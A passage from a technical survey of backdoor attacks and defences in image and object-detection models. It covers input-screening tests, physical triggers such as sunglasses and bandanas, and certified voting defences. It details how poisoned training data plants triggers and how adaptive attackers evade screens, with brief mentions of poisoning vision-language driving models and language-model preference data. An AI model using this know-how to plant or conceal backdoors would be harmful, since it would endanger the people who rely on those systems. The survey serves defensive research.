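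An attacker can also target STRIP directly. Gao and colleagues added mixtures of triggered and clean images to the training data with random labels, which trained the model to give uncertain predictions on such mixtures. The attack still succeeded 99.95% of the time, and the entropies of triggered and clean inputs overlapped. But the attack also pushed the entropy of clean images above 3.0, near the maximum for ten classes, so a defender who checked those values first would notice. STRIP also has trouble with triggers that work only on certain classes, since mixing in an image from another class can stop them from working.

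### SCALE-UP: brightening the image

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, describe a test for people who can see only the model's final answer, such as the buyer of a sealed lock:

1. Multiply every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 in turn, cutting off anything above the maximum.
2. Run the model on the five new images.
3. Calculate the share of them that receive the same label as the original. Flag the input if this share is above a threshold.

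Clean images from some classes keep their predicted labels under brightening more often than those from others. If the defender has a few clean images of each class, a second version of the method adjusts the score for this difference.

How much of a faint trigger remains after multiplication depends on how dark the photograph is, because pixel values are capped at 255. A pattern with value 200 and α = 0.1 might raise a pixel in a dark area from 20 to 38. Multiplying by 3 gives 60 and 114, so the difference grows from 18 to 54. In a brighter area, the pattern might raise a pixel from 100 to 110. Multiplying by 3 turns both values into 255, and the pattern disappears.

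Guo and colleagues report that SCALE-UP achieves an AUC of 0.97 against BadNets on CIFAR-10, while making predictions take about 5% longer. They also give a mathematical explanation, but it applies in the limit where poisoned images become as numerous as clean ones, which is far from a realistic attack. Their main comparison did not include an ordinary blended trigger. When Hou and colleagues tested one, SCALE-UP's AUC was 0.64 on CIFAR-10 and 0.53 on 200 classes of ImageNet.

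An attacker who controls training can defeat the method by teaching the model to classify triggered images correctly when they are brightened. This reduced the method's AUC to 0.47 in a BadNets test. It also made the trigger fragile, so adding a little random noise to each input stopped most of the attacks.

### IBD-PSC: amplifying the model instead

Pixel values have a maximum but a model's weights do not. Hou and colleagues therefore leave the image alone and amplify part of the network. Most image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which bring activations to a standard scale, multiply them by one learned number and add another. IBD-PSC makes both learned numbers 1.5 times as large in some of these layers:

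1. Starting from the last layer and working backwards, amplify more and more layers until the model misclassifies over 60% of a small clean set. The experiments used 100 images.
2. Make five versions of the model. The first amplifies the layers found in step 1, and each of the others amplifies one more.
3. For each input, note the original model's answer and average the probabilities that the five versions give to it.
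4. Flag the input if the average is above 0.9.

For five versions of a genuine photograph of the receptionist, the model might give the correct name probabilities of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, an average of 0.36. For a photograph containing the trigger, the probability of the predicted name might stay above 0.95 in every version.

The table shows AUCs against the blended trigger when 10% of the training data is poisoned. TeCo, another method in the comparison, checks how consistently predictions hold up under different kinds of image corruption.

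| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 200 classes |
|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.453 | 0.799 |
| TeCo | 0.675 | 0.958 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.644 | 0.531 |
| IBD-PSC | 0.998 | 0.989 |

IBD-PSC was clearly the best, but its result depends on amplifying the right layers. When Hou and colleagues amplified every layer, the AUC for the blended trigger on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.664. They also tested poisoning rates down to 2%, which is still 1,000 images in CIFAR-10, but not with blended triggers.

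In a further test, an attacker who controlled training taught the model to stay accurate on clean images under amplification. This hardly helped the attacker in most cases, because the defender's layer search usually selected different layers from the attacker's. The lowest AUC was 0.82, for an attack that slightly warps the image.

### A detection rule with a fixed false-alarm rate

STRIP's threshold relies on clean entropies following a bell curve. Xian and colleagues set theirs in a way that works for any continuous score and comes with a guarantee. They score n clean images and choose the threshold λ so that

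F(λ) = 1 − r + √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where F(λ) is the share of those images that score no more than λ, r is the highest false-alarm rate the defender will accept, and δ is the risk that the true rate exceeds r. The square root allows for bad luck in the choice of clean images. With 1,000 images and δ = 0.05, it equals 0.043. To keep false alarms below 10%, the defender would therefore set the threshold so that only 5.7% of the clean images score above it.

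With 1,000 clean images, the formula can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below 4.3%, and guaranteeing 1% would take more than 18,000 images. A defender with fewer images can set the threshold at the highest clean score. The chance that none of 1,000 random clean images scores in the top 0.3% is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the defender can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.3%. But the method then catches only triggered images that score higher than all 1,000 clean ones.

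The guarantee assumes that future clean inputs come from the same distribution as the reference images. If the lock company takes its reference photographs in summer, winter hats and dark mornings could raise the false-alarm rate. The guarantee also does not cover how many triggers the rule will catch, which depends on the score.

To find the best possible score, Xian and colleagues study a simplified case. Clean data follow a multidimensional bell curve with mean zero and covariance Σ. The model is linear, with weights θ, and the trigger adds a fixed vector γ whose length the defender knows. The most effective trigger of that length points in the same direction as θ, so a defender who has the weights can work out what γ is. A classical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, then gives the rule that catches the most triggered inputs at any fixed false-alarm rate. It flags inputs with a high value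 of

s(z) = zᵀΣ⁻¹z − (z − γ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − γ)

The first term measures the distance from the input z to the centre of the clean data, and the second measures the distance from z to the centre of the triggered data. Both allow for the spread of the data in each direction.

With a real network the defender doesn't know γ, so the practical version keeps only the first term and applies it to the activations f(z):

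s(z) = (f(z) − m)ᵀ M⁻¹ (f(z) − m), with M = (1 − b)S + b(tr(S)/d)I

Here m and S are the mean and covariance of the clean images' activations, d is the number of activations, tr(S) is the sum of their variances, and I is the identity matrix. The adjustment b is needed because a small clean set gives a poor estimate of the covariance. One of the networks tested had 4,096 activations, so with only 1,000 images S would have no inverse.

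This version is no longer provably the best. It flags anything unusual, whether or not a trigger is the cause. It still did much better than STRIP, as these AUCs show:

| Attack | CIFAR-10: STRIP | CIFAR-10: Xian and colleagues | Traffic signs: STRIP | Traffic signs: Xian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| Adaptive-Patch | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

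The new method's last two traffic-sign results, for Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, may be swapped. The table uses b = 0.5. In the appendix, setting b to 0.4 and 0.6 gave 0.91 and 0.86 for Adaptive-Blend, but at least 0.99 for Adaptive-Patch. Adaptive-Blend's true figure is therefore probably nearer 0.87 than 0.99, which is still well above STRIP's.

Against the ordinary blended trigger on CIFAR-10, the method's AUC stayed at 0.96 even when the attacker had poisoned only 0.3% of the data. It did worse, with an AUC of 0.82 on traffic signs, against an attacker who controlled training and deliberately shrank the distance the method measures.

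TED-LaST, the 2025 method that follows an image through the network's layers, also screens individual inputs and did well against Adaptive-Blend. Abbasi and colleagues warn in their 2025 survey that attackers can get round input screening with triggers that vary from image to image or survive the defender's transformations.

### False alarms at a busy door

Suppose the lock company has 500 employees who each use the door four times a day, for a total of 2,000 daily entries. A screen that flags 1% of clean images would stop 20 entries a day. In the blended-trigger test on CIFAR-10, IBD-PSC flagged 2.64% of clean images outside the target class and SCALE-UP flagged 19.8%. At those rates, they would stop about 53 and 396 entries a day. If an intruder tried the trigger once in a month of 20 working days, IBD-PSC would raise more than 1,000 false alarms for each real one, and the guards would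 soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

False alarms are most common in the target class. IBD-PSC flagged 18.3% of its clean images, probably because amplification tends to push every image towards that class, and images already in it keep their label. At that rate, the finance director, as the target, would be wrongly stopped three or four times a week. If alarms concentrate on one person like this, the company has a reason to test the model for a backdoor with that person as its target.

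The company can reduce the burden by screening only the entries where a mistake would be serious. If only ten people are allowed into the vault, the screen needs to check only images that the model identifies as one of those ten. That might be 40 entries a day, with about one false alarm at IBD-PSC's lower rate.

### What to do with a flagged input

A flag doesn't identify the person in the photograph, so the lock shouldn't accept the model's second choice. It should stay shut until the person passes a check that doesn't use the model, such as a badge or a guard. This delays a genuine employee by a minute. An automated service with no one to ask might have to reject the input, so each false alarm does more harm.

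The lock should also limit repeated attempts. If a screen misses 10% of triggered images and the attempts are independent, an intruder who can try ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one image past it.

Guo and colleagues compare input screening to a firewall that can block malicious inputs and help trace them. To trace them, the company needs to keep the flagged images, with the time and predicted name of each. Several strangers identified as the same person would be strong evidence of a backdoor, and their photographs might contain the actual trigger. The company could then train the model on images with the real trigger and correct labels, the only repair that held up completely in the 2026 comparison by Zhu and colleagues.

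## Glasses, stickers and other physical triggers

Almost every defence result so far comes from patterns that researchers added to image files. An intruder at the lock company's door would more probably wear the trigger. A worn object looks different from one photograph to the next, which makes the attack less reliable, but it also looks like an ordinary part of the scene. Few researchers have tested defences against real objects. In the most thorough study of worn triggers, four well-known defences mostly failed, though the experiment's design may partly explain the results for two of them.

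### Five people and two pairs of glasses

Chen and colleagues included a small physical test in their 2017 experiments. They photographed five friends from five angles in black sunglasses and again in red-framed reading glasses, taking 50 photographs in all. To test one person, they poisoned the training set with the 20 photographs of the other four people in the same glasses, plus up to 180 face images with the glasses blended in digitally. The training set contained no images of the test person's face.

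With 40 poisoned images, the sunglasses worked every time for two of the five people. For the other three, the success rate stayed below 100% even with 200 poisoned images (0.03% of the training set). The reading glasses were less reliable, but with 80 poisoned images they worked in at least one of the five photographs of each person. Some of the successful photographs showed little more than the side of the glasses.

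Each person's success rate is based on only five photographs, so the differences between people may be due to chance. Even a success rate of one in five is enough for an intruder who can turn their head and try again.

### Seven objects on ten faces

For *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) built a much larger collection by photographing ten volunteers indoors and outdoors, 535 times without a trigger and 2,670 times with one of seven trigger objects. They replaced the last layer of three networks already trained on faces, then fine-tuned the last two layers on poisoned data. The attacker controlled only the data and changed the labels of the poisoned images. The researchers repeated each attack with every volunteer as the target.

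The table shows results when 25% of the training photographs were poisoned. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then clean accuracy.

| Object | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100%, 98% | 98%, 90% | 96%, 90% |
| Sunglasses | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 94%, 99% |
| Face tattoo, outline | 99%, 99% | 99%, 90% | 95%, 92% |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 99%, 99% | 99%, 90% | 95%, 93% |
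| White tape | 98%, 98% | 95%, 97% | 81%, 94% |
| Bandana | 98%, 100% | 99%, 100% | 98%, 94% |
| Clip-on earrings | 69%, 92% | 58%, 89% | 85%, 63% |

Six of the seven objects made effective triggers. The sunglasses hardly affected clean accuracy, but on ResNet50 the stickers and tattoos lowered it by nine or ten percentage points from the 99–100% that the networks achieved without a backdoor. A company that knew what accuracy to expect would notice the drop.

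The earrings worked poorly as a trigger because the networks relied little on the edge of the face. When the researchers digitally moved the earrings to the middle of the face, the attack's success rate on VGG16 rose from 69% to 99%. When they moved the sunglasses to the neck, the rate fell from 99% to 81%. The earrings also reduced clean accuracy. Wenger and colleagues think that because the networks relied so little on the earrings, they linked the volunteers' facial features with the target's name and then misidentified people who were wearing no trigger.

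The researchers blurred the test photographs, compressed them and added noise. With the larger objects, the bandana and the sunglasses, the attack often kept working even after clean accuracy had visibly dropped. The bandana also worked on 95% of face images taken from phone videos filmed in a new setting. Abbasi and colleagues are more cautious about physical triggers in general, which they describe as sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality.

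An attacker may not need to photograph anyone wearing the trigger object. When Wenger and colleagues digitally added the sunglasses or bandana to the training images, people wearing the real object could still activate the backdoor.

### Four defences against worn objects

Wenger and colleagues tested four defences on the six objects that worked as triggers. The table's first defence column gives the share of backdoored models that Neural Cleanse flagged. The next two give the share of poisoned training photographs that each defence found, and the last gives the share of triggered inputs that STRIP caught when its threshold allowed 5% false alarms.

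| Object | Neural Cleanse | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 60% | 44% | 43% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 41% | 47% | 41% |
| Tattoo, outline | 0% | 43% | 54% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0% | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Bandana | 0% | 45% | 42% | 39% |

Trigger size can't fully explain Neural Cleanse's failures. The method looks for a class that an unusually small change can produce, so its trouble with a large trigger like the bandana is unsurprising. But it also missed every tattoo model, and the tattoos were only about as big as the earrings.

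STRIP works only if the trigger survives being mixed with clean images. It missed 59% of inputs with sunglasses as the trigger, even though opaque sunglasses should survive mixing better than a faint pattern. Wenger and colleagues point out that digital triggers tend to have distinctive patterns and very bright pixels, which remain visible when mixed with another image, while everyday objects are harder to make out.

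Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering look for poisoned images whose activations form a separate group within the training data. Spectral Signatures found 41–45% of the poisoned photographs, but removing the images it flagged and retraining the model lowered the attack's success rate by less than 2%. Activation Clustering found 41–54% of the poisoned photographs, with a false-positive rate of 58–74%.

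Wenger and colleagues attribute these two failures to the triggers being real objects. A network trained on faces may already represent things like glasses and scarves, so a triggered photograph activates many of the same neurons as a clean one. As evidence, they report that the correlation between the activations of clean and triggered photographs was 0.60 to 0.86 in the last convolutional layer and 0.33 to 0.74 in the last fully connected layer.

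This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The sunglasses had the lowest correlation of any object in both layers, so they should have been the easiest to find, yet Spectral Signatures found only 41% of them, no more than for any other object. The paper also gives no correlations for a digital trigger to compare these figures with. And two groups of activations can be highly correlated overall but easy to separate if a few neurons consistently differ.

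### When most of the target's photographs are poisoned

The poisoning rate offers another explanation. If K classes have equal numbers of clean images and a share r of all the training data is poisoned, the poisoned share of the target class is

r / (r + (1 − r)/K)

With r = 0.25 and K = 10, poisoned images made up 0.25 / 0.325, or 77%, of their class. Both methods that search the activations assume that poisoned images are a minority of their class, which was not true here.

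The training set had about 428 clean photographs, or 43 per volunteer, and about 143 poisoned ones. The target therefore had about 186 photographs, only 43 of them genuine. Activation Clustering usually flags the smaller group as poisoned, which here would be the genuine photographs.

Spectral Signatures would fail in a similar way. Suppose the two groups separate perfectly and their centres are a distance D apart. The average of the whole class is then 0.77D from the genuine photographs and 0.23D from the poisoned ones. The method scores images by their squared distance from this average along the line between the two centres, so the genuine photographs score about 11 times as high and are removed first.

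The disappointing result after retraining was also to be expected. Removing 44% of the 143 poisoned photographs leaves 80, which is about 16% of the remaining data even if the method removed no clean photographs. Wenger and colleagues had found that poisoning 15–25% of the data was enough for a highly effective attack.

In a dataset of ten people, poison becomes the majority of the target class at any rate above 9.1%, so an attack that needs 15% will always break these two methods' assumption. It would also be very easy to catch by counting the photographs of each person, since the target might have 186 while everyone else has about 43.

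Physical attacks can work with much less poison. In a separate test on nine kinds of household object, with a smiley sticker as the trigger, attack success levelled off at around 90% once the poisoning rate passed 5%. At that rate, poisoned images would be about 32% of the target class. In another test, attacks using the six objects still succeeded between 68% and 100% of the time when the attacker could contribute photographs of only ten of the 75 people in the dataset. Success rates for the sunglasses and bandana stayed above 95% with up to 500 people. In the 2017 glasses experiment, 40 to 200 poisoned images would have been roughly 8% to 30% of a typical person's photographs.

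Wenger and colleagues tested the defences only at a 25% poisoning rate, so their results don't show how well Spectral Signatures or Activation Clustering would work against a physical trigger in a small part of the target class. The results for Neural Cleanse and STRIP are better evidence, because neither method assumes that the target class is mostly clean. Testing lower rates may not require recruiting volunteers, since Abbasi and colleagues describe public datasets, and tools for building more, in which the triggers are everyday objects already found in large image collections.

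### Hats that open the door by accident

Other people own objects similar to a physical trigger, and these can also activate the backdoor, which helps the defender. Wenger and colleagues photographed volunteers in 26 common accessories, including scarves, masks and jewellery. In the models with a bandana backdoor, more than half of these accessories activated it over 50% of the time, and hats and headbands were especially likely to do so.

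The sunglasses backdoor was more selective, with an average accidental activation rate of 20%. Three volunteers wore eyeglasses in their clean photographs, so the network had learned that glasses alone don't indicate the target. When the researchers removed those three people from the training data and retrained the network, all 15 other pairs of sunglasses they tried activated the backdoor every time.

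The lock company could use this to check for a backdoor by having employees try on hats, glasses and scarves before it relies on the system. If the system identifies several people in headbands as the finance director, something is wrong. The check is easy but not conclusive, because an attacker can make the backdoor more selective by adding correctly labelled photographs of similar objects to the training data. Adding photographs of five other bandanas greatly reduced accidental activations but didn't eliminate them.

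### Identifying the object

Trying on accessories can be done digitally too. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, combine trigger inversion with a catalogue of objects that a person might plausibly wear. Given a suspected target class t, the method works as follows:

1. Search for a pattern v that makes the network choose t when added to clean face images. The search minimises L(x + v, t) + λ₁TV(v) + λ₂‖v‖₁, averaged over the images. TV measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, so it favours patterns with few edges, and the last term keeps the pattern from spreading over the whole image.
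2. Take each object in the catalogue, at several sizes, and find the position where its pixels best match v.
3. Paste the object there on clean images and measure how often the network chooses t.
4. Rank the objects by this rate.

The pattern from step 1 needn't look like anything. It only has to show roughly where the trigger goes and what colour it is.

Raj and colleagues used the same YouTube faces and DeepID network as the 2017 experiments. They trained 50 backdoored networks, each with a different hat, mask, bow tie, fake moustache or pair of sunglasses as the trigger, and ten more that responded only when two objects appeared together. The defender's catalogue held items similar but not identical to the triggers. The baseline was a brute-force search that pastes every object at many positions and sizes without using v.

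In the table, "named" means an object of the right type and colour was among the top five. "Working object" means the top-ranked object, or pair of objects, fooled the network more than 80% of the time.

| Test | Named: Raj and colleagues | Named: brute force | Working object: Raj and colleagues | Working object: brute force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object, catalogue of 50 | 74% | 56% | 92% | 82% |
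| One object, catalogue of 151 | 68% | 38% | 96% | 84% |
| Two objects together | 20% | 0% | 80% | 10% |

The method often found an object that triggered the backdoor, but not the one the attacker had used. That may be enough for a buyer deciding whether to reject a lock, but it is less useful to a guard who needs to know which object to look for.

Deciding whether a network has a backdoor was harder. The method repeats the search for every name and flags the network if any object fools it more than 80% of the time. On ten backdoored and ten clean networks, this caught 94% of the backdoored ones but also flagged half of the clean ones, with an AUC of 0.817. With 1,283 names and 50 objects, there are 64,150 combinations, so it is not surprising that a clean network has a weakness somewhere. Raj and colleagues interpret the false alarms as accidental backdoors, similar to TrojAI's "natural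 Trojans".

Raj and colleagues blended the objects into the training images at 20–40% opacity, and the tests also used pasted objects. Because nobody wore the objects, the 74% may not hold for people in front of a camera. The defender's catalogue also has to contain something like the trigger.

Their attacks also cast doubt on the idea that a trigger object must be on the face. The 50 single-object triggers included bow ties, and even the least successful trigger worked 87% of the time. The results may differ from those of Wenger and colleagues because Raj and colleagues trained the whole network on poisoned data, while Wenger and colleagues kept most layers of a network that had already learned to concentrate on faces.

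The lock company could ask people to remove hats and glasses, as border control does. That would stop most of these triggers, but not facial expressions such as a smile or raised eyebrows, which Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020) used as triggers in *FaceHack*. They report that their triggers evaded the leading defences of the time.

### Traffic signs and other object detectors

A face-recognition network gives one answer per photograph, whereas an object detector, such as the one in a driver-assistance system, draws boxes around many objects and labels each one. A backdoor can therefore also make a detector miss an object or detect one that isn't there. *CIS-BA* (2025) reports that researchers have used a T-shirt as a physical trigger for detectors, and describes this area of research as still at an early stage.

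*BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a backdoor learned from digital images carries over to real traffic signs. The trigger was a blue square, and the attacker controlled training. On digital test images, the backdoor hid 93% to 98% of triggered signs, depending on the detector. On photographs of real signs with a physical trigger, it hid 60% to 85%. Digital tests can therefore considerably overstate how well a physical attack works, though a detector that missed 60% of marked stop signs would still be dangerous.

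Attackers who could only poison the data did much worse at hiding signs. One such attack hid 70% of the real signs from the DINO detector but only 0.5% from another, Faster R-CNN. For some detectors, securing the training run therefore removes much of this risk.

Changing a sign's label was easier, but the usual measure overstates the attack's success. In a data-only attack on Faster R-CNN, the detector reported the attacker's label for 94% of the real signs, but it also reported the correct label for 99% of them, so most signs received both. Dunnett and colleagues recommend measuring how often the detector still reports the true label as well as how often it reports the false one.

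They also tried to repair the detectors they had backdoored. After fine-tuning or FT-SAM with 50 or 100 clean images, the sign-hiding attack still succeeded more than 40% of the time in most cases. FT-SAM had worked far better against blended triggers in image classifiers, but those tests used 2,500 clean images. They also tried compressing the input images, but no compression level substantially weakened the attack without also badly damaging normal detection.

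Newer driving systems add a language model that describes the scene and suggests what to do. In *FIGhost*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) attacked both these systems and ordinary detectors by putting a mark that is invisible in normal light on a real sign. They report that the attack evaded existing defences. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an average success rate of 90% with graffiti and cross-lingual text as triggers and 2.5% of the data poisoned, which is a tenth of the poisoning rate in the face-recognition defence tests.

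Two recent defences are designed for detectors. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, screen incoming images with a method called TRACE, which needs only the detector's outputs:

1. Blend different backgrounds faintly into the image and record how confident the detector is about each object. Confidence in a real banana changes with its surroundings, but confidence in an object that a trigger has conjured up stays almost constant.
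2. Paste a small picture of an easily recognised object, such as a stop sign, at different places in the image. If the image contains a trigger that hides objects, the detector loses confidence in the stop sign near it.
3. Flag the image if the first test gives unusually steady results or the second gives unusually variable ones.

One of the tested attacks resembles a physical trigger because it adds no pattern to the image. The backdoor activates when two ordinary things appear together, such as a person and an umbrella. TRACE's AUC against this attack was between 0.75 and 0.85, lower than against most of the digital patches. STRIP reached about 0.60 at best. SCALE-UP, the brightening test, stayed below 0.4, so it usually rated clean images as more suspicious than triggered ones.

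Zhang and colleagues also trained object detectors specifically to evade TRACE. Against the strongest version of an attack that makes objects appear, TRACE's AUC fell to 0.62, while the attack's success rate fell from 97.5% to 73.3%. They count this in the defence's favour because the attack became so much less effective, though a 73.3% success rate might still be enough for an attacker.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) propose the other defence, DistScan, in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*. It examines the finished detector without looking for a trigger. A detector first makes many rough predictions, then discards the duplicates. DistScan runs clean images through the detector, counts how often each class appears among the rough predictions and compares the proportions with those in the training data. Backdoor training tends to shift the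 predicted proportions, even when no trigger is present.

DistScan classified 97% of 288 detectors correctly, 27 points better than the best existing method that could be applied. The main results use the threshold that worked best on those same 288 detectors, and a buyer would not know that threshold. Each attack disrupted a whole scene at once, and the triggers were patterns of varying size and position. Because DistScan makes no assumption about what the trigger looks like, it might also detect a backdoor that responds to a T-shirt, if the attack shifts the class proportions in the same way. A backdoor that affects only one kind of object might shift them much less.

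## What can be guaranteed mathematically

Almost every result so far shows how a defence performed against particular attacks, and a new attack can overturn such results, as Adaptive-Blend did. A certificate is a proof that also covers attacks nobody has tried yet. It guarantees that the model would give the same answer to a particular input even if an attacker had changed up to r training examples:

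g(D, x) = g(D', x) for every dataset D' with |D △ D'| ≤ r

Here g(D, x) is the answer to input x after training on dataset D, and |D △ D'| is the number of examples that must be added or removed to turn D into D'. The formula does not include the trigger, so the guarantee holds for any trigger, whether a cartoon at 2% opacity or a bandana. But except on very easy tasks, the r that current methods can guarantee is smaller than the number of images a real attack needs.

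### Voting among models that share no data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain a certificate from a simple vote:

1. Divide the training images into k parts, using a rule that looks at one image at a time. Levine and Feizi add up the image's pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder as the number of the part.
2. Train one model on each part. Sort the images first and fix the random seed, so that the same part always produces the same model.
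3. Show the input to all k models and choose the class with the most votes. If there is a tie, choose the class that comes first in the list.
4. Subtract the runner-up's votes from the winner's, halve the result and round down. This is r. (If the runner-up would win a tie, subtract one more vote before halving.)

An added image goes into one part, so it can affect only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. Suppose 30 of 50 models identify a photograph as the receptionist and 12 as the finance director. The lead is 18, so r is 9. Nine added images could at most produce a 21–21 tie, which the receptionist wins because it comes first in the list.

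Altering an existing image counts as two changes, because it amounts to removing the original and adding a new version that may land in a different part. The same vote lead therefore protects against half as many altered images as added ones.

The defender never needs to see the clean dataset. If the lock company trains on suspect data and the lead for the photograph at the door is large enough, the clean data would have produced the same answer, though that answer could still be wrong. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, note that the guarantee stops a backdoor only if the trigger would not fool a model trained on clean data. A faint pattern probably wouldn't, but large sunglasses hide part of the face and might cause mistakes even without poisoning.

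### The votes needed against a known attack

In the 2017 face-recognition experiments, 57 added images were enough to plant a backdoor triggered by sunglasses, and 115 were enough for one triggered by a faint cartoon. Guaranteeing an answer requires a lead of 114 votes if 57 images are added, and 230 if 115 are added. The lead can't exceed the number of models, so the defender needs to split the training data into at least as many parts as the required lead, and more if the models ever disagree.

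More parts mean less data for each model. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results. "Median r" is the number of changes at which half the test images are still both correctly classified and certified. Training times are totals for all models on one graphics processor.

| Dataset | Parts | Median r | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of one model | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% | 6.6 hours |
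| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% | 13.5 hours |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 20 | 89.2% | 73.9% | 2.2 hours |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 4 | 55.9% | 35.6% | 2.7 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% | 2.4 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | – | 44.5% | 23.2% | 5.0 hours |

A model can learn a good deal from 50 images of digits because digits are so easy to recognise, and the vote's guarantee easily covers 57 or 115 added images. On CIFAR-10, splitting the training data into 250 parts leaves each model with about 200 images. The models then disagree so often that the median r is lower than with 50 parts, even though the highest possible r rises from 25 to 125.

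The lock company would be in a worse position, because it has forty photographs of each employee and the insider in the earlier example added sixty. Withstanding those sixty would require a lead of 120 votes, and therefore at least 120 parts, but an employee's photographs can appear in at most forty of them. A model that has never seen an employee is unlikely to vote for that person, so the lead could hardly exceed 40 and r could hardly exceed 20. The company would need at least 120 photographs of each employee, even if its models could learn a face from a single picture. In the 2017 dataset, which had about 470 images per person, 230 parts would leave each model with about two pictures of each face.

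### Better ways of counting the votes

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) refines the vote with a method called Finite Aggregation, which cuts the data into k × d pieces and gives each piece to d models. Each model still sees about 1/k of the data. Because several models share each piece, the defender can calculate more precisely how much one added image could damage the vote.

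*Run-Off Election* (2023) proposes a second round of voting, in which every model chooses between the two leading classes, including those that first voted for neither. This uses votes that the original method wastes. The table shows the share of test images with a correct, certified answer. The last two columns use 16 times as many models as the plain vote.

| Dataset | Parts (k) | Changes | Plain vote | Finite Aggregation | Best run-off version |
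|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 200 | 86.5% | 87.9% | 88.4% |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 15 | 64.1% | 63.8% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 10 | 46.4% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 20 | 19.4% | 19.9% | 27.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 50 | 13.6% | 15.8% | 20.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 60 | – | 11.1% | 15.0% |

The last row comes closest to the 57 images used in the sunglasses attack. There, even the best method guarantees a correct answer for only about 15% of CIFAR-10 test images. For 115 images, more than 230 of the 250 models would have to agree, which must be very rare when each model is right about a third of the time.

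*Run-Off Election* also reports 47.6% at 20 changes on CIFAR-10 with 32 models per part, compared with 27.5% with 16. The same doubling made almost no difference on traffic signs, so the 47.6% figure needs confirmation.

Computing time is a smaller obstacle than accuracy. Finite Aggregation took 47.3 hours to train on CIFAR-10 with 250 parts, but a run-off among the original models took about three hours and still gave better guarantees against large numbers of changes. Wang and Feizi saved time by making each network narrower. They trained 16 narrow networks on 1.28 million ImageNet pictures, shrunk to 64×64 pixels, in 2.9 hours, while a single wide network took 5.3 hours. But the narrow networks took almost six times as long to classify the test images, and 16 models can never guarantee a prediction against more than eight changes.

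*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes n examples to learn, no defence can withstand more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a dataset of N. If the conjecture is true, voting among the most data-efficient models comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. To guarantee much more, a defender would then have to collect more data or find models that learn from fewer examples.

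### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly extended the voting method to new settings. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) develops certificates for classifiers that learn from a few examples on top of a pretrained model, and still uses Levine and Feizi's method as a state-of-the-art baseline. Pretraining reduces the number of examples each model needs, but the defender has to trust the pretrained model. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies the voting method to networks of linked records, where examples are not independent.

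Much larger guarantees are possible if the attacker can change only labels. Levine and Feizi's version for this case trains each model on all the pictures but only the labels in its own part. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, it reached 89.0% accuracy and a median r of 392 label changes. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) tightens these certificates when there are few parts, but only for very wide networks. Both results would cover the attack by Lee, Kim and colleagues that changed only labels and used features already present in ordinary images, but neither covers an attacker who adds a pattern or a pair of glasses to the pictures.

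All these figures describe the worst case. Levine and Feizi assume that the attacker can choose a different set of poisoned images for each test image, while a real attacker has to settle on one. In practice, voting can help against far more poisoning than the certificate covers. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) reports a test in which an attacker manipulated 10% of the data used to teach a language model which answers people prefer. For one target, the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model and 1.5% against a vote of 20 models. A vote of 20 can certify at most ten changes, so the certificate would not have covered this attack. But the test involved only one attack, and a different one might do better.

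### Randomized smoothing: limiting the size of the trigger

Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, limit the size of the pattern as well as the number of poisoned images. Their method applies randomized smoothing, which averages a model's behaviour over random noise, to the training data:

1. Make N copies of the training set. In each copy, add fresh random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
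2. Train one model on each copy.
3. For each model, add a fixed noise pattern to the incoming image so that it resembles the training images. Then let the models vote.
4. From the votes, calculate a lower bound p_A on the winner's share and an upper bound p_B on the runner-up's, allowing for the limited number of models.

If r training images contain the same added pattern δ, the answer is guaranteed to be the same as it would have been without the pattern in training, provided that

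‖δ‖ < σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) / (2√r)

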